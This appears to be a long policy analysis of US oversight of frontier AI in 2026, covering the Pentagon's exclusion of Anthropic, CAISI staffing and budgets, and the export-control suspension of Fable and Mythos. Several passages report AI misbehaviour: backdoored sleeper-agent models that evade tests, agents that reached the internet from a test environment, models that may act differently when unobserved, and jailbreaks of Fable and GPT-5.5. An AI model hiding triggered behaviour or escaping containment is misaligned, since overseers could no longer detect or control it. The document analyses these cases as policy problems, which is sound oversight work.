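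Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority needed only to find Hegseth's decision reasonable. The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and what it saw as Anthropic's objection to a military operation. The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, had inferred much less from similar evidence. The refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the military operation, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

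The FASCSA designation is still in force, but contractors do not have to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Civilian agencies may use Claude because Lin's injunction still stands. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that when Michael was asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he told CNBC, "Not for sort of war activities". He also complained that Anthropic forbids weapons development and battlefield management. Those restrictions would go well beyond the two limits in the San Francisco court's record.

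Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, but this prediction is based on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

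### Leverage over a supplier

The Pentagon's purchases gave it little leverage. Its contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, while Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The designation was a bigger threat because it affected what other companies could buy. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with doubts. Both figures come from Anthropic, which was asking the court for protection.

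Nine months later, Anthropic had kept its two limits, and the Pentagon had given up, at least for war, a model that Hegseth credited with "exquisite capabilities". The pressure may have affected competitors more. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government can now potentially use FASCSA against any American supplier whose limits on use conflict with its operational needs.

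But the Pentagon used this leverage to seek more freedom to use the model. The disputed contract terms would not have given it any more information about how Anthropic trains its models or what goes wrong inside the company. Instead, they would have removed a safety limit set by the people who knew the model best.

The Pentagon, as a customer, could bargain for oversight. It could ask every AI supplier to report within 72 hours when a model escapes its test environment, to hand over internal test results, and to provide a version with reduced safeguards for government testers. Companies that want defence work would have a reason to accept. But these terms would bind only the companies that sell to the Pentagon, and a later defence secretary could drop them.

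Such an arrangement also needs suppliers to be frank about their models' weaknesses, and the dispute may have made them less frank. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the San Francisco court that the government's actions would chill professional debate about risk. On the appeals court's reading, however, Hegseth acted only because Anthropic refused a contract term. If that is right, a company that accepts the terms can still admit that its model is unreliable.

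### The technical argument about Claude

The official reasons for the designation came from a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, one working day after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, which the government did not rebut. Michael repeated the warning in a court declaration on 17 March, but by 24 March he was writing only about the risk from updates. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

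This reflects badly on how the department's leaders used technical advice. Michael assessed Anthropic's risk while negotiating with the company, although the department's own regulations assign that assessment to the undersecretary for intelligence. The episode is weaker evidence about the department's testers, who had been approving Claude models for a year and may never have seen the memo.

The worry about updates is more serious. Anthropic, like any other developer, could in theory train a hidden behaviour into a new model before delivering it. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Testers who did not know the trigger would be unlikely to find it by chance. If one prompt in a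 million set it off, 10,000 random test prompts would have about a 1 percent chance of including one.

Judges at the appeals hearing in May saw this problem. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer suggested the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". But replacing a supplier that states its limits openly with one that doesn't would not solve the technical problem. The Pentagon would learn more by inspecting how its suppliers train and store their models, and it could make these inspections a condition of purchase.

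### What NSPM-11 demands of military AI

On 5 June 2026, during the litigation, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It directs defence and intelligence agencies to cooperate with AI companies so that national-security staff in general can use the best frontier models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agencies must also ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and comply with the law and government policy.

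Engineers use these four words for different qualities. A reliable model gives good results consistently, and a robust one keeps doing so when conditions are unusual or an enemy interferes. A steerable model follows its user's directions. A controllable model is one that people can correct or stop. Testers can measure reliability and robustness with enough trials. Controllability is harder to measure because a model may accept correction in a test but behave differently when it has more freedom, as OpenAI's agents did when they found a way onto the internet.

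The Anthropic dispute was about steerability. A commander would call a model steerable if it carried out any lawful order. A developer may want the model to refuse some requests because it handles them badly or because the user could be an impostor. NSPM-11 could support either side, since a model that refuses unexpectedly and a model that attacks the wrong target are both unreliable.

Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons, and that the weapons be tested realistically. The directive doesn't set a number for acceptable failures, so much of the work of deciding when a model is reliable enough falls to the AI office and the operational test office, which both lost staff in 2025.

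NSPM-11 sets conditions for the AI the government uses. A model the military uses could meet all of them while its developer loses control of the next model during training.

### A government project instead of a supplier

Some people want to end the supplier problem by having the government direct frontier development itself. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the United States would start such a project by 2027 or 2028, and argued that it should. He expected the companies to keep a role, much as aircraft makers build fighters for the Pentagon. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed something similar in November 2024. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all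 mental work.

Security is the most persuasive reason for a state project. A company's model is a set of files that a foreign spy could copy, and commercial offices were not built to keep out intelligence services. The military has guarded sites, cleared staff and counterintelligence officers. It could also keep dangerous results secret without having to negotiate with a company that wants publicity. Aschenbrenner also thinks it would be reckless to leave control of such powerful technology to a start-up's chief executive when the government has a chain of command under an elected president. In a state project, an official could order a training run to stop.

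The government would still depend almost entirely on private companies, which employ the researchers and own or rent the data centres. Anthropic's share sale alone raised about six times the Pentagon's 2026 request for autonomy and AI. Officials could pay for access to the computers, but they couldn't order researchers to stay, and many of the best are foreign citizens who would struggle to get a security clearance. The president probably couldn't take over the companies without authorisation from Congress, either. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, because he lacked that authorisation.

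Outsiders would find out much less about a classified project. Hugging Face, Transluce and a group of volunteers uncovered several of the 2026 incidents from public traces, and METR could publish its review because OpenAI let it. In a classified project, people who did the same work might face prosecution. The developer and the overseer would also have the same boss, who would have staked a great deal of money and reputation on the project's success.

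In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson of the think tank Forethought argued that merging the companies' efforts would probably do more harm than good. Their main worry was concentrated power, because a single project would have no rivals to check it and whoever controlled it could become extremely powerful. They were less sure whether merging would improve security, since a single project would also attract more determined spies. The Anthropic dispute illustrates how rivals can be a check. Competing suppliers set different limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and one went to court over them. In a state project, staff could object or resign, but no separate company could refuse.

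### The Manhattan Project comparison

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, relied on contractors more than its reputation suggests. The army directed and paid for the project, but the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, and the University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos. The project is therefore a precedent for the government directing contractors, which is close to what Aschenbrenner had in mind.

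The comparison is poor in other ways. In 1942 there was no atomic industry to take over and there were no civilian customers to serve. AI companies already have products and paying users, and a state project would have to run that business, close it or leave it outside. The scientists also knew what they were trying to make, and one explosion could show whether they had succeeded, but frontier AI has no such end point. The army could control enriched uranium and plutonium because only its own plants made them in quantity, whereas computer chips are already in data centres around the world. The sums are also larger now. The whole project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money, which is less than half of what Anthropic raised in one sale of shares.

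The project also failed to keep the bomb's design secret. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists tested a close copy in August 1949. AI developers would have to protect models that a spy could copy in full. Hiding an AI project's existence might be impossible. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would notice the vast data centres it needed and might try to sabotage them.

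Secrecy did keep information from the government's own overseers. Few members of Congress knew what they were funding, and Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. After the war Congress gave the work to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which it made responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. In December 1949 the commission's Hanford plant deliberately released radioactive iodine over nearby towns in an experiment that was kept from the public until 1986. Congress split the commission in 1974, partly because critics said it could not regulate an industry it was also promoting.

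## Hiring experts and paying for the work

Any civilian or military office that tests frontier models has to find people who can do the work. There are few of them, and the companies whose models need testing employ most of the best ones.

CAISI's six teams need a wide range of skills. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, one team looks for ways to hijack or jailbreak AI agents, and another measures what American and foreign models can do. A third covers hacking, and a fourth covers chemical and biological risks. The Applied Systems team studies how models perform in real work and whether benchmarks measure what their designers intended. The last team manages agreements with companies and helps write guidelines. This work requires machine-learning engineers who can get a model's best performance out of it, measurement scientists who know how uncertain a result from ten runs is, and biologists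 who can tell dangerous answers from textbook information. To oversee development as well, the government would need people who have trained large models and can read a training log, and security specialists who know how spies would steal a model's parameters.

CAISI probably has about 30 staff. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many, and The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the number at roughly 100. CAISI's staff would average five people on each of its six teams, so one resignation can remove a fifth of the government's civilian capacity to test for biological risks, for example.

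The rest of the government employs far more technologists, but most of them run networks, databases and websites. Nearly 20,000 federal IT workers had also left under the Trump administration by June 2026, a net loss of about 16,700 after new hires, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026).

### The American and British budgets

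Published comparisons of the two institutes' budgets seem to disagree. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News says the British institute gets about eight times as much funding as CAISI, while Transformer says it gets almost six times as much.

The two ratios differ mostly because Transformer and the Associated Press count different sums as CAISI's money. Congress allotted the centre $10 million for fiscal 2026. It also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. Adding half the loan to the appropriation gives $15 million. UK AISI says its funding is £66 million a year, or about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used in May. That is 8.8 times $10 million and 5.9 times $15 million, so Transformer's ratio fits closely and the Associated Press's is a little low.

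| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Money per year | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan | £66 million (about $88 million) |
| Staff | About 30, inferred from Transformer's ratio | Roughly 100 |
| Top of the ordinary pay range | $197,200 | £145,000 (about $195,000) |
| Who can apply | US citizens | Potentially any nationality |

The smaller figure, $10 million, is the better guide to what CAISI can rely on, because the loan covered a period that ended on 30 September 2026 and temporary money can't pay for permanent staff. CAISI could also receive less than $10 million. Federal Budget IQ reports that in the 2026 spending agreement, Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research but only "up to" $10 million of it to CAISI.

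The administration's 2027 budget request would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to a June presentation by NIST (2026). It would also cut NIST's laboratory programmes from about $844 million to $729 million, and CAISI may need to borrow measurement specialists from those laboratories.

### Why experts are hard to hire

Pay is the best-known problem. NIST's 2026 job notice *Research EngineerScientist, Agent Security* offered between $121,785 and $197,200 for a researcher to study the security of AI agents. The upper figure is the legal limit on most ordinary federal salaries. The New York Times reports that many of UK AISI's staff turned down "multimillion-dollar" packages at AI companies. Even a $2 million package would be about ten times the federal limit.

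Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't pay more, though. Its August 2026 job notice, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top grade, a technical allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the normal civil-service base salary of £74,605, bringing the total to about the American limit. The institute has attracted around 100 people at these rates, so the American pay ceiling can't be the main reason CAISI is smaller. The ceiling may still deter the most sought-after researchers, especially in San Francisco, where CAISI has one of its two offices.

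Shares are a separate obstacle, because AI companies pay their staff partly in stock. It is a crime for federal employees to work on a matter that would affect their own finances. The law exempts small holdings of publicly traded stock, up to $15,000 when the matter concerns a particular company. A researcher with $2 million in OpenAI shares would have to sell them, stay away from work that could affect OpenAI, or get a waiver. OpenAI is still privately held, so its employees can't sell their shares on an exchange. Tax law helps somewhat by letting officials who must sell postpone the capital gains tax. One NIST job notice also requires the new employee to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after that.

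Selling shares during a boom can be very expensive. Ian Hogarth, the chair of UK AISI, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined the institute in 2023. The New York Times puts the company's value at about $4 billion at the start of that year, and reported in May 2026 that it could soon reach $900 billion. A stake worth $100,000 at the first valuation would be worth up to $22.5 million at the second, though later share issues would have reduced this.

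Ethics rules also restrict officials who recently worked for AI companies. For a year after leaving an employer, an official normally needs an ethics officer's permission to work on a matter in which that employer is a party. A former Anthropic engineer would need this permission to test Claude during that year, even if they were the person best qualified to do it.

Hires who do classified work wait longer, because background checks for a top-secret clearance were taking around eight months on average in early 2025. At that rate, someone on a two-year tour would spend a third of it unable to see the most sensitive tests, unless the agency granted interim access. Unclassified testing can continue in the meantime. CAISI's citizenship rules exclude some candidates altogether, whereas UK AISI says it may be able to take applicants of any nationality. It sponsors their clearances, though they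 should normally have lived in Britain for five years to get one. The head of its red team, Xander Davies, is a 25-year-old American who went to London after Harvard.

Federal hiring is slow even when a job doesn't require a clearance. The average hire took about 100 days in fiscal 2023, against a government target of under 80. An expert with a company offer may not wait that long.

Experts considering a government job also have to consider whether it will last. New federal employees usually serve a probationary period in which managers can dismiss them easily. In February 2025 the administration was preparing to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, according to Fortune (2025), which cited Axios and Bloomberg. The cuts were aimed at probationary staff, and many people at the AI institute were at risk because it was only 15 months old. The institute went on testing models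 and was advertising for research scientists by December, so Axios was too strong in calling it "gutted". But anyone comparing a government offer with a company's would have noticed the planned cuts.

Events in 2026 probably made it harder for CAISI to hire experts. It lost two directors, and in October the White House planned to take three more of its senior officials, as Reuters reported. The centre has also largely stopped publishing, which is how researchers tend to build their reputations.

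### Ways around the rules

Managers have several legal routes past these obstacles. Each one deals with only some of them.

Direct-hire authority lets an agency with a severe shortage of candidates skip the usual ranking of applicants, including the preference for military veterans. CAISI used it in its 2026 job notice for agent-security researchers. The authority can take weeks off the hiring process, but it doesn't address pay, shares or clearances.

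A temporary appointment suits experts who want to serve for only a year or two. In January 2025, NIST advertised a temporary AI supervisor's post with direct hire and kept the vacancy open for six days (*Supervisory IT Specialist (AI) Job*, 2025). The drawback is turnover. If everyone in an office of 30 stayed for two years, the office would have to replace 15 people a year, and each departure would take away knowledge of how earlier models behaved.

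Federal agencies can also borrow staff from universities and non-profit research organisations under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, for up to two years with a possible extension to four. Borrowed staff can stay on their home payroll while the agency reimburses some or all of the cost, so a professor who earns more than the federal limit doesn't have to take a pay cut. Companies can't lend staff under this act. CAISI also offers guest-researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, and its Applied Systems team takes research associates through a National Academies programme. There seems to be no public count of how many people have joined in these ways.

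The largest effort is the US Tech Force, which the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched in December 2025. It aimed to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, to work in government for two years. OPM screens the applicants and sends agencies a shared list to hire from. By April its first three lists held just over 700 candidates, including 353 for software engineering and 201 for data science, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*.

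Getting them into offices took much longer. By May the programme had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started work. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that about 60 had started by June and about 500, half the goal, by 17 November. The Energy Department's chief information officer blamed slow onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security reviews of cloud services, wrote that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult, and his agency then temporarily put him on leave. OPM says it will reach the goal.

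Tech Force shows that the government can recruit several hundred engineers within a year, but it is weaker evidence that the government can recruit people to oversee frontier AI. The early lists were for general software, data and product jobs, and even 1,000 hires would replace only about 6 percent of the net loss of IT workers. Later additions were more relevant. Executive Order 14409, as published by the White House, gave OPM 60 days to expand the programme's routes for cybersecurity specialists. In August, OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans, with early-career workers making up at least 33 percent of all outside hires (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). That target will bring in young engineers, but the scarcest people in AI testing have already spent years building the models.

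### What a budget buys

A rough calculation shows how many people CAISI could employ. Suppose that an expert costs $300,000 a year: $190,000 in salary, $65,000 in pension, health insurance and other benefits, and $45,000 for office space, equipment, travel and a share of the support staff. If the annual budget is B, the cost per person is k, and a share c of the budget goes on computing and other programme costs, the number of staff is

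N = (1 − c) × B / k.

| Annual budget | $300,000 each, nothing for computing | $400,000 each, nothing for computing | $300,000 each, 30% for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 33 | 25 | 23 |
| $20 million | 66 | 50 | 46 |
| $100 million | 333 | 250 | 233 |

These budgets correspond to real proposals. CAISI has $10 million now, the House bill to establish CAISI in law would allow $20 million, and the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, has suggested $100 million. Such a bill only authorises spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

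At $300,000 each, about 30 staff would use up nearly all of CAISI's $10 million annual appropriation, which suggests that the loan has paid for much of the centre's computing and other work. The computing for tests can be expensive. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the computing cost of running one benchmark on a single model at more than $220,000, nearly three-quarters of the cost of an expert for a year. If each of the 40 evaluations that CAISI had completed by May 2026 had cost as much, the total would have been more than $8.8 million.

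Many tests are far cheaper, and a developer may let CAISI use an unreleased model for free, but then the developer decides how much testing the government can do. UK AISI warned in a July briefing that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

Britain spends most of its extra money on things other than salaries. If UK AISI paid 100 people its top ordinary rate, their salaries would total £14.5 million, or 22 percent of its annual funding. Even if it employed twice as many people and paid their pensions, it would have a large sum left for computing, contractors and research grants. It also has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion.

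Two think tanks have estimated in detail what a larger CAISI would cost. The Institute for Progress estimated the staff, computing and programme costs of the centre's assigned tasks, and concluded that even a "limited" version needs $26 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an expanded centre with its own high-security computing, which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Testing dangerous models on the government's own secure machines therefore adds far more to the cost than a few extra salaries.

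### Whether money is the real limit

Members of both parties support a bigger budget for CAISI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", because the people it needs could easily earn more elsewhere. Obernolte, a Republican, had earlier proposed raising the figure in his bill to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the centre would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), from the free-market Manhattan Institute, argues that CAISI has the right focus but too little capacity. OpenAI has also asked for more funding for CAISI.

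There is a reasonable case for a small team. A company could run the expensive tests on its own computers while a few government experts chose the tasks, watched the runs and read the records. In some of this work, skill seems to matter more than the size of the team, as UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 suggests. A small office is also easier to staff with excellent people and easier for companies to trust with secrets.

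This plan works only while the companies keep cooperating, and the experts would need enough access to notice if a company had run a test badly. It would also work poorly in busy periods. If three developers each wanted a model tested in the same month, a cyber team of five would have to rush all three tests or make two developers wait, while a larger office could run the tests at the same time.

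Transformer doubts that money is the main problem, since even a budget on the British scale might not give CAISI the authority to do its job. Britain's experience supports this. UK AISI has a budget of nearly $90 million a year but no regulatory power and no right to see inside a training run. The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers don't receive information about how companies train their leading models. UK AISI, however, says it has "privileged access to their development approaches". Both accounts may be true if companies share some of their methods and withhold the rest, but either way the companies decide what to share.

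More money also won't necessarily pay for oversight. In its request for $28 million, NIST says the increase is meant to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and achieve dominance over foreign competitors. CAISI could spend much of it promoting the industry.

On 30 September 2026 NIST's careers page listed all six CAISI teams as not hiring, so the shortage of experts isn't the immediate limit either. Qualified people willing to take the pay cut had nowhere to apply, perhaps because the centre was waiting for its next budget or for new leadership. More money would fix that fairly quickly and pay for larger samples and longer tests. But it would not have made officials consider CAISI's results when they restricted Mythos and Fable.

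### Experts who come from the companies and go back

Most people who know how to build a frontier model learned it at a company that builds them. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, previously led alignment work at OpenAI. UK AISI's chief technology officer and chief scientist have both worked at OpenAI. An office that refused to hire such people would have trouble judging what the companies told it.

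Testers may go easy on a company, usually without any bribe, because they have friends there or hope to work there next. A tester deciding whether to call a result "concerning" or "inconclusive" may pick the milder word without thinking about why. Testers on short tours have to look for their next job sooner, and Tech Force is designed for people to return to industry. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are among its 37 corporate partners, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*. The companies offer training, nominate their own employees for temporary service and help to create jobs for people who leave the programme. The employees they lend are managers who take unpaid leave, as FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* explains.

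The law covers the most obvious conflicts of interest. The criminal rule on personal finances also applies to the financial interests of an official's current employer and of any company where the official has arranged a job or is negotiating for one. An OpenAI manager on leave with a promised job to return to could not test OpenAI's models without a waiver. Former officials may not represent a company before an agency on a specific matter they handled in government. But this doesn't stop a tester from going to work for a company whose models he or she has just examined, as long as someone else represents the company on that matter.

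A departing tester also knows the government's secret test questions and which tricks its testers tend to miss. Confidentiality rules forbid sharing this knowledge, but the tester would still remember it while designing a developer's next model. CAISI would have to replace some of its secret tests whenever experienced staff left for a developer, which adds to the cost of two-year tours.

Managers can keep staff from testing their former employers' models, but this is hard in an office of 30 with only a handful of companies to test. If two of the five people on a team came from OpenAI, only three could test its next release. A larger staff and longer appointments would make it easier to keep people away from their old employers' models. The administration could also be too suspicious of industry experience. In April it removed a new CAISI director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four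 days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. Other researchers with the same background may conclude that the government doesn't want them.

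## Turning a test result into a decision

Neither CAISI nor the NSA can make a developer act on a test result, so an official who wants to delay, restrict or stop a model needs a law that allows it. Congress has not passed one for frontier AI, so officials must rely on laws about exports, defence supplies, foreign emergencies, government purchasing and consumer protection. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The company's two newest models were offline a day after Amazon complained about one of them.

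### Five laws that officials could borrow

| Power | Original purpose | Could it stop training? | Speed | How a court might treat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls (2018 act) | Keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals | Only indirectly, by barring foreign staff | Hours | Judges usually defer, but remote use of a model is a poor fit |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Secure supplies for national defence | Perhaps, by redirecting computers | Days or weeks | No precedent for blocking a model |
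| Emergency economic powers (1977 act) | Block dealings that involve a foreign threat | Hardly, if the developer is American | Days | Judges have blocked comparable uses |
| Procurement rules | Protect the government as a buyer | Only through contract terms | Days to months | An appeals court deferred to the Pentagon in September 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission Act (1914) | Fair competition and, since 1938, consumer protection | Only if the company misled or harmed consumers | Months or years | Familiar law, but the agency has to prove its case |

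Export controls are the fastest of these. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can privately notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The bureau has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to certain Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the chip maker Nvidia received some in 2025. The 2018 act exempts these decisions from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a company has to argue that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond the act. Cremean (2026) argues in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that courts will uphold export decisions made under the act.

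The weak point is whether using a model counts as an "export". Sending a model's parameters abroad clearly does, and showing them to a foreign engineer in California probably does too. But a customer who types a question into Claude receives only an answer, not the parameters. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under the controls, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

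Commerce could reply that access lets a rival copy a model through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would be enough. The export rules let a company share the machine-readable form of a program with foreign staff in the United States, even though a patient engineer could reconstruct the controlled source code from it.

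Export controls also don't restrict what American engineers do in an American data centre. A letter could bar a developer's foreign researchers from working on a model, which would slow most frontier companies badly. Rozenshtein warns that such a letter could also shut out the people needed to fix the problem.

The Defense Production Act lets the president put defence orders ahead of other work and allocate "materials, services, and facilities". Read broadly, this might allow him to take a data centre's computers away from a training run by assigning them to other work. No president has tried this with AI, and a court might well object to using a supply law to stop a training run.

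Under the 1977 emergency powers act, the president can block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Harvard Law Review describes the act as a weaker basis for restricting a model than export controls, partly because it exempts "informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exemption when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act did not authorise Trump's tariffs.

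As a buyer, the government can refuse a model or exclude its maker, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, but the company can still train models and sell them to everyone else. The FTC can act against a practice that deceives consumers, or that causes them substantial injury they could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. It can ask a judge for an injunction, and in 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete algorithms built from improperly used pictures. The FTC might have a case against a developer that promised customers its test systems were isolated when it knew they weren't, but it would have a much weaker case against one whose model was just very good at hacking.

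### The shutdown of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. The US government, UK AISI and others had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

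Some officials were already worried about who could use Mythos. They had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China, according to a Washington Post report described by Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, which draws on the same Post report, suggests that officials may have prepared the controls before Fable's release.

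On Thursday 11 June, during a call with White House officials about another matter, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned that his researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had already told Anthropic. The officials referred Jassy to Treasury Secretary Bessent, and Jassy told him that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. Axios reports that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning. Bessent, National Cyber Director Cairncross and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, held an emergency meeting, according to Digital Today, citing Politico.

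Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic got. Politico reported that the administration asked it to withdraw the models voluntarily within 24 hours. An official told Axios that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade the company. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., allowed 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and worked on other models too. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

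Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model. This applied in every country, including the United States, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans who were using Mythos to repair software.

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick's legal grounds were a provision for interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that he did not mention hacking or the conversation with Jassy. The military intelligence rule is a strange basis for stopping Canadians from using a chatbot, since it concerns a few hostile countries, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for applying it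 worldwide.

The other provision also has a problem. It covers technologies that several departments have identified together, but Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

A legal-technology company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the restriction a week later, which may have made the case moot. The next developer to receive such a letter could therefore be just as unsure whether it is lawful.

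### Eighteen days to reopen

Anthropic's senior engineers arrived in Washington on Sunday 14 June. According to Transformer, Chris Fall, CAISI's director at the time, held technical meetings with the company and officials on Monday. By Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. Officials were reportedly asking for safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer knows how to build. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles, who had attended the emergency meeting, later pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic reopen access.

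On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the talks had produced "significant progress". According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, he let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with organisations listed in an annex to his letter and their foreign staff. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable, but it came back first because the government could choose its users. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day.

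In that last letter, quoted by Hindustan Times (*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*), Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks in the models and deal with them
- work "diligently" with the government on protocols, standards and releases for these and future models
- tell the government about any malicious activity

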